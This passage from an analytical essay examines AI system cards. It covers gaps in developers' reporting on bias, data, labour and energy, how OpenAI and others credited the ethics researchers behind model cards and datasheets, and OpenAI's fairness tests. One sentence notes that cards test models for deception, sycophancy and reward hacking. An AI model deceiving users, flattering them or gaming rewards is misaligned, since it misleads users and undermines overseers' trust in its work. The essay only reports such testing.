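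Outsiders can fill only some of these gaps. Anyone with access to a model can test whether it writes differently about men and women, but only the developer and its contractors know how much they paid the people who labelled the data. The organisations that developers invite to test frontier models don't fill the gaps. Reuel and colleagues looked at such evaluations by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, but excluded them from their analysis because the evaluations covered other subjects, such as biosecurity.

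The study measured whether developers reported a test and in how much detail, but not whether the test was any good. A detailed report on a poor bias test could therefore get full marks.

### What conference papers can show

Silva and Oduro studied research papers instead of company documents. They used a language model to sort, by title and abstract, 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, just ahead of ethics papers at 6.0%. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Audits of a system appeared in 0.4% of the safety papers and 4.9% of the ethics papers.

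Much of the difference between 11% and 78% follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined ethics research as research on harms to people and groups, including discrimination, and safety research as work on problems such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They didn't count catastrophic risk by itself as a social harm, so a paper on preventing a model from helping with a biological attack would count as a safety paper that mentions no social harm, even though such an attack could kill thousands.

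Silva and Oduro acknowledge that it is "partly true by construction" that research on race counts as ethics, so they added measures that don't depend on the two categories. Of the 254 papers they found that focused on race, only three had abstracts that described racial harm in the language of safety. The others included studies showing that filters for toxic language, a common safety measure, can work badly for speakers of African American English. This is better evidence that the two fields describe harm differently.

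Research on discrimination grew alongside safety research. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and the number of those focused on race rose from 17 to 69. Both numbers grew slightly faster than the conferences did.

Conference papers are also a poor guide to what companies test. Only 11 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about dangerous-capability evaluations, yet these tests take up much of a typical system card. Because the papers and the cards differ so much on that subject, the papers are weak evidence of how the cards treat discrimination.

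### What newer cards contain

The documents for some leading models still cover the older AI ethics subjects. According to *AI Transparency Atlas*, Google covered training data and sustainability for Gemini 3 in 2025, and Meta covered the environmental footprint of Llama 4. Anthropic's September 2026 summary for Claude Opus 5.5 also covers bias.

However, OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April 2026, includes no bias tests, results by group, or information about data sources, labour or energy. A reader couldn't tell from the card whether OpenAI had checked if the model draws most nurses as women and most company directors as men. OpenAI based the product's safeguards on those of an earlier version, so it may have tested for bias before. We also can't tell from one card for an image product what developers usually do.

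The Images card does cover harms to people living now, such as realistic fake pictures that are sexual or political. OpenAI describes hidden watermarks and other data that can help identify an image as machine-made. Cards for language models have added other subjects. OpenAI tested GPT-5 for deception and for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. For Claude 4.5, Anthropic investigated reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly, and assessed the model's welfare.

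How complete a card looks depends on which subjects a researcher counts. *AI Transparency Atlas* gave xAI's documentation a score of about 80%, while Wan and colleagues gave the company 14 out of 100. The two studies covered different xAI models, and *AI Transparency Atlas* used language models to assign its scores, but the weight each study gives to different subjects probably explains much of the difference. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, tests of safety and severe risks make up 45% of the score, fairness and bias tests 3%, and energy 1%. It has no category for the people who prepare the data, so a developer loses no points for leaving out labour.

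### Why do developers report so little?

Changed priorities explain part of the decline. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay". They also said that companies often test for social impacts only when it helps sell the product, affects the business or is required by regulation. This would explain why tests for hate speech and other sensitive content have declined less, since an offensive reply can embarrass a company and its customers.

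Secrecy is a more likely explanation for the lack of information about data. A developer that names its sources may help copyright holders sue it, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright lawsuit. Companies may also want to hide from competitors how much computing they use.

Wan and colleagues think these pressures can't be the whole explanation, because IBM earned all 34 upstream points while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. They conclude that companies have a real choice, but companies don't all face the same pressures. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, mainly sell to other businesses, which may ask for this information before they buy. IBM also estimated that one of its Granite models cost only $10 million to build, so it may have had less to protect than a company spending far more on a frontier model.

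General-purpose models are also harder to test for discrimination than a smile detector, because they have so many uses. One person Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that bias depends too much on context for general tests to exist. Even so, a developer could report results by group for a few common uses.

Difficulty is a much weaker excuse for leaving out energy and labour. Developers reported environmental costs in more detail in 2022 than in 2025, which means many of them knew how. A company that rents its computers may be unable to get the figures, but the 2025 Index still awarded the point if the company explained what was missing and why. Reuel and colleagues attribute the lack of reporting on labour partly to a lack of reliable methods. But a company can find out its workers' pay and location from its own records or its contractors, even if reliable methods may be lacking for measuring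 the psychological effects of moderating disturbing material.

Developers could also have moved the information to other documents, which may explain why a particular card lacks a section. That doesn't explain the low scores in these studies, because Reuel and colleagues searched developers' websites, technical reports, blogs and press releases as well as their cards, and Wan and colleagues also looked beyond the cards.

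Some information may since have moved to documents that the EU requires or encourages. Most of the reports for the 2025 Index date from May and June of that year, before developers had to publish the EU's summary of training content, so companies may now disclose more about their data sources. But only regulators can see what a developer reports in the EU's documentation form about how it dealt with biases in its data, so some developers may be doing more about bias than either study could count.

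## Were AI ethics researchers given credit?

Citation is only one measure of credit, since a developer can use the ethics researchers' methods without naming them, or name them and ignore their advice. OpenAI cited the model cards paper in its early system cards, and several of the researchers became well known. They have had little authority over what companies release, and some but limited influence over which harms developers take seriously.

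### The footnote in OpenAI's cards

In a footnote to the GPT-4 card, OpenAI named model cards as an inspiration and cited Mitchell and colleagues' paper. The same footnote appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covers GPT-4's ability to read images, and in the DALL·E 3 card published eight days later. Mitchell and her eight co-authors, including Gebru and Raji, therefore got formal credit while OpenAI was still establishing the system card format.

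The footnote also cites OpenAI's DALL·E 2 document. In the GPT-4V card, OpenAI names the five people who wrote that document. Two of them, Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger, were lead authors on *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the 2020 paper that cited model cards and datasheets. OpenAI took the GPT-4 card's definition of red teaming from the same paper. So people who knew the ethics researchers' formats in 2020 helped write the DALL·E 2 document, OpenAI's first system card, two years later. This is stronger evidence of a debt than the footnote, because "inspiration" is vague.

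The datasheets paper received less credit. It isn't among the 38 references in the GPT-4V card or the 34 in the DALL·E 3 card. OpenAI used public photo collections, including Labeled Faces in the Wild, to test whether GPT-4V recognised people's gender, age and race equally well across groups. Gebru and colleagues had written a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, noting that most of the faces were male and White, but OpenAI cited only the people who made the collection. The omission may not have affected the results, since OpenAI also used FairFace, a set designed to be balanced by race, gender and age.

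In 2023, Anthropic also cited the model cards paper in the card for Claude 2, and Google cited it in its technical report on the first Gemini models.

### When the footnote disappeared

By August 2024 OpenAI had dropped the acknowledgement. Its GPT-4o card has 60 references, and the model cards paper isn't one of them. The footnote is also missing from the introductions to its card for the reasoning model o1 (2024) and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

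The table compares these cards with four documents on auditing and safety frameworks.

| Document | Date | Credit for the ethics researchers' formats or methods |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 card | March 2023 | Footnote citing the model cards paper |
| OpenAI, GPT-4V card | September 2023 | Same footnote |
| OpenAI, DALL·E 3 card | October 2023 | Same footnote |
| Casper and colleagues on auditors' access | 2024 | Cites Raji and her co-authors on weaknesses in audits |
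| OpenAI, GPT-4o card | August 2024 | None in the introduction or references |
| OpenAI, o1 card | December 2024 | None in the introduction |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Acknowledges Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks for particular features |
| NVIDIA's risk policy | 2025 | Uses model cards, but doesn't cite the 2020 internal audit |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 card | August 2025 | None in the introduction |
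| Brundage and colleagues on frontier auditing | January 2026 | Acknowledges earlier research on algorithmic auditing |

The research papers on auditing give more credit than the company documents do, partly because of custom. Researchers have to show how their work differs from earlier work, and reviewers complain if they don't, while a company publishing a safety policy has no such duty.

OpenAI's GPT-4o card doesn't cite the model cards paper, but its references include press releases from Shutterstock and Deloitte, and they list an announcement by the health software company Epic twice. This makes the omission hard to defend on the grounds that company reports cite few sources.

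A better defence is that people stop citing an idea once everyone uses it, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". Few scientists cite the inventor of the bar chart when they draw one, and nobody considers this plagiarism. By August 2024, OpenAI had published several system cards and no longer needed to explain the format. The GPT-4o card also cites the GPT-4 and GPT-4V documents, so a reader can still follow the citations back to Mitchell and colleagues in two steps.

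Most readers won't take those steps, though. Someone who first sees the format in a 2025 card could reasonably conclude that OpenAI invented it to report on dangerous capabilities. That is why losing the footnote matters, even if nobody at OpenAI meant to hide anything.

OpenAI still cited ethics researchers for their work on harms after it stopped crediting them for the card format. In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI discusses the risk that a voice model will work less well for people with some accents, and cites a paper on the social impact of generative AI by Irene Solaiman and colleagues. The paper's co-authors include Mitchell, as well as Lama Ahmad, who worked on the card at OpenAI. OpenAI also cites a survey of the harms of algorithms co-written by Andrew Smart, the second author of the 2020 internal audit paper.

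At least some frontier developers cited the ethics researchers, but OpenAI acknowledged them less as system cards became more important. Most of the cards examined here come from one company, so they can't show what every developer did.

### Public recognition

Several of the researchers are public figures. *Time* magazine named Gebru one of the 100 most influential people of 2022. Its first list of influential people in AI, published in September 2023, included Gebru, Buolamwini and Raji alongside the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. That month, Raji and Chowdhury attended a closed US Senate forum on AI with Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

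The researchers have mostly complained about how others used their work and whose warnings people took seriously. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell described the risks of large language models.

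The four replied on March 31. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise machine-made media, and pointed out that they had proposed these themselves in 2021. But they thought these recommendations were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

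The letter would appear in a citation count as credit for the four researchers, but they thought it used their names to support priorities they rejected. Unlike a complaint about being left out, this one can't be resolved by adding a footnote.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. His departure and the enormous attention his warnings received raised the question of whose warnings counted. When CNN asked him about earlier critics such as Gebru, he said that their concerns were less existentially serious than the possibility of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. He didn't deny that Gebru had spoken up first, and his answer was more a judgement about which harms matter most than a refusal to give her credit.

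In 2019, before companies published safety frameworks, Gebru objected that her own field, AI ethics, sidelined the work of Black women. If she was right, some of the credit was lost before the frontier safety community took up these practices, and "AI ethics researchers" is too broad a label for the people who lost it. A company could cite a well-known professor of AI ethics and still overlook the people whose work that professor built on.

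None of these statements contains an accusation that a developer took a particular document or test without credit. The charge that safety researchers renamed older work is usually this general, which makes it hard to check.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argued more specifically in *Safety Co-option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations had taken over decisions about acceptable risk while promoting weaker standards than safety engineers use for systems such as nuclear plants. But they were defending safety engineering, which is older than both AI ethics and frontier safety. As with red teaming, the practices came from several fields, so no single group can claim all the credit.

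Khlaaf knew OpenAI's work first-hand. OpenAI thanks her in the GPT-4 card for comments on drafts. In a footnote, it also cites her advice to use clearer terms than "red teaming" and agrees with it, but says it is still using the term for now, for simplicity.

### The departures from Google

Gebru and Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, helped write the 2020 proposal for internal audits. Both left Google within about a year of its publication, and the circumstances of their departures are disputed.

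Gebru's departure from Google followed an argument over a paper she had co-written. "Stochastic Parrots" criticised very large language models for their energy use, their biases and the difficulty of documenting so much training data. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google co-authors. She set conditions for doing so, and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree a date to leave. On December 2, 2020, Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says she was fired.

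Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff. He wrote that the team had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline and had ignored relevant research on making models more efficient and less biased. Google was in effect accusing the team of giving other researchers too little credit. *MIT Technology Review*, which saw a draft, reported that the paper did mention some work of this kind. Thousands of people, including more than 2,000 Google employees, signed a letter supporting Gebru.

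Google dismissed Mitchell on February 19, 2021. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules, including by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Axios had reported in January that she was using software to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

Google's managers made both decisions two years before OpenAI published the GPT-4 card, and the first dispute concerned criticism of a technology that Google was developing, so these events don't show that safety researchers pushed out ethics researchers. They do show how little protection an internal critic had. The 2020 audit depended on employees being able to tell a company's leaders not to go ahead with a product, and two of the people who designed it lost their jobs after conflicts with their own company's leaders. Google kept using model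 cards without the person who had led the work on them.

### Jobs and authority since then

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in December 2021. Mitchell joined Hugging Face, where the model card is the standard format, so she arguably gained influence over how thousands of developers document their models. In these positions, neither woman has a say in whether OpenAI or Google releases a frontier model.

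Other researchers have worked in both communities. Solaiman led OpenAI's research on the staged release of GPT-2 and later moved to Hugging Face to work on policy. Khlaaf, who had studied the hazards of OpenAI's code-writing model, became chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which had proposed algorithmic impact assessments. Raji has had an advisory role at Canada's AI safety institute. Governments and research groups have evidently treated experience in one field as useful in the other.

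In the acknowledgements of its GPT-4 card, OpenAI names 41 outside testers and thanks 14 people, one of them also a tester, for comments on drafts. None of the 15 people who wrote the model cards and datasheets papers is in either group, or among the testers named in the cards for GPT-4V, DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o. OpenAI may have asked some of them and been refused, since several were publicly critical of the company's products. It did recruit other people with expertise in fairness.

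Named testers get recognition but little power. In each of these cards, OpenAI says that taking part "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI". The disclaimer protects testers who disliked the plans, but it also confirms that they had no say in approving them. OpenAI gave more substantial credit to ten people who worked on tests in African languages for GPT-4o, naming them in the card and releasing the tests for others to use.

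Outside safety researchers lacked authority too. The Alignment Research Center couldn't test the final version of GPT-4 or stop its release. The difference in authority between safety and ethics researchers is mainly inside the companies, where staff who work on severe risks write reports for a committee that can recommend safeguards or a delay. OpenAI's published framework includes no comparable committee for staff who find that a model discriminates. The complaint about authority is therefore well founded, although it also matters whether researchers work inside or outside the company.

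### Influence over which harms count

The GPT-4V system card has the best evidence that ethics researchers changed a product. OpenAI cites *Gender Shades* and four other works as evidence that computer vision systems can work worse for some groups or stereotype them. It then tested GPT-4V and found that the model recognised gender, age and race about equally well across groups. OpenAI still took further steps, which suggests that equal accuracy was not its only concern.

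OpenAI went further and made the model refuse most requests to guess such traits, reasoning that equal performance could still lead to unequal harm, depending on how people used the tool. For example, a system that guesses everybody's race equally well could still help a police force single out one minority. OpenAI had adopted the ethics researchers' argument as well as their measurements, and for the argument it cited Simone Browne's *Dark Matters* and Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology*, two books about race, technology and surveillance.

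OpenAI also mentions privacy and the laws on analysing faces as influences, alongside the researchers' work. The restrictions made the model less useful to blind people, another group that technology often serves badly. Blind testers repeatedly asked it to describe the faces of people they met and of their own relatives. OpenAI said it was working on a way to describe faces to them without identifying anyone by name.

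The influence on DALL·E 3 was more clearly limited. OpenAI cites a paper on misogyny in large collections of images and text, co-written by Abeba Birhane, who also studied AI auditing. Public collections often contain sexualised pictures of women, so filtering sexual images out of the training data can remove a disproportionate number of pictures of women. OpenAI made its broad filters less strict and added narrower ones, partly to correct this.

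Early users of DALL·E 3 still got pictures of people who were mostly White, young and female. OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT rewrite vague requests to describe a more varied group. It scored several versions of this method on how closely the rewritten requests matched its goals:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Original instructions to ChatGPT | 60.8 |
| Improved instructions, used at launch | 64.0 |
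| Improved instructions, plus a second rewrite by GPT-4 | 75.3 |
| Improved instructions, plus a second rewrite by a specially trained GPT-3.5 | 77.1 |

The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. OpenAI launched with the second method, which achieved about a fifth of the improvement that the best method did. OpenAI says it was balancing the results against speed, performance and user experience. Rewriting a request can also move it away from what the user wanted, so more rewriting isn't always better. The ethics researchers had helped define the problem, but OpenAI decided how much delay to accept in addressing it.

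Mitchell and colleagues' influence continued after the footnote disappeared. For GPT-4o, OpenAI compared the model's performance on its three standard voices with its performance on 27 English voices from a wide range of countries, and found small differences that were not statistically significant. It also reported that on a translated set of school science questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 54 percentage points lower in Hausa than in English, while GPT-4o scored about 19 points lower. Mitchell and colleagues had wanted developers to break down their results in this way, but OpenAI did not cite them when it did so for GPT-4o.

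OpenAI tested whether o1 took race, gender and age into account in questions such as who should get priority for a kidney transplant, a use that its rules forbid. The model did better than GPT-4o when the prompts only implied these traits, but worse when they stated them. OpenAI published the unfavourable result, but in its discussion of the test it named no level of bias that would have required a safeguard or a delay.

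With GPT-5, OpenAI acted on much less certain evidence about a different kind of harm. It had no definitive evidence that the more advanced version of the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated that version as highly capable in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards its framework required.
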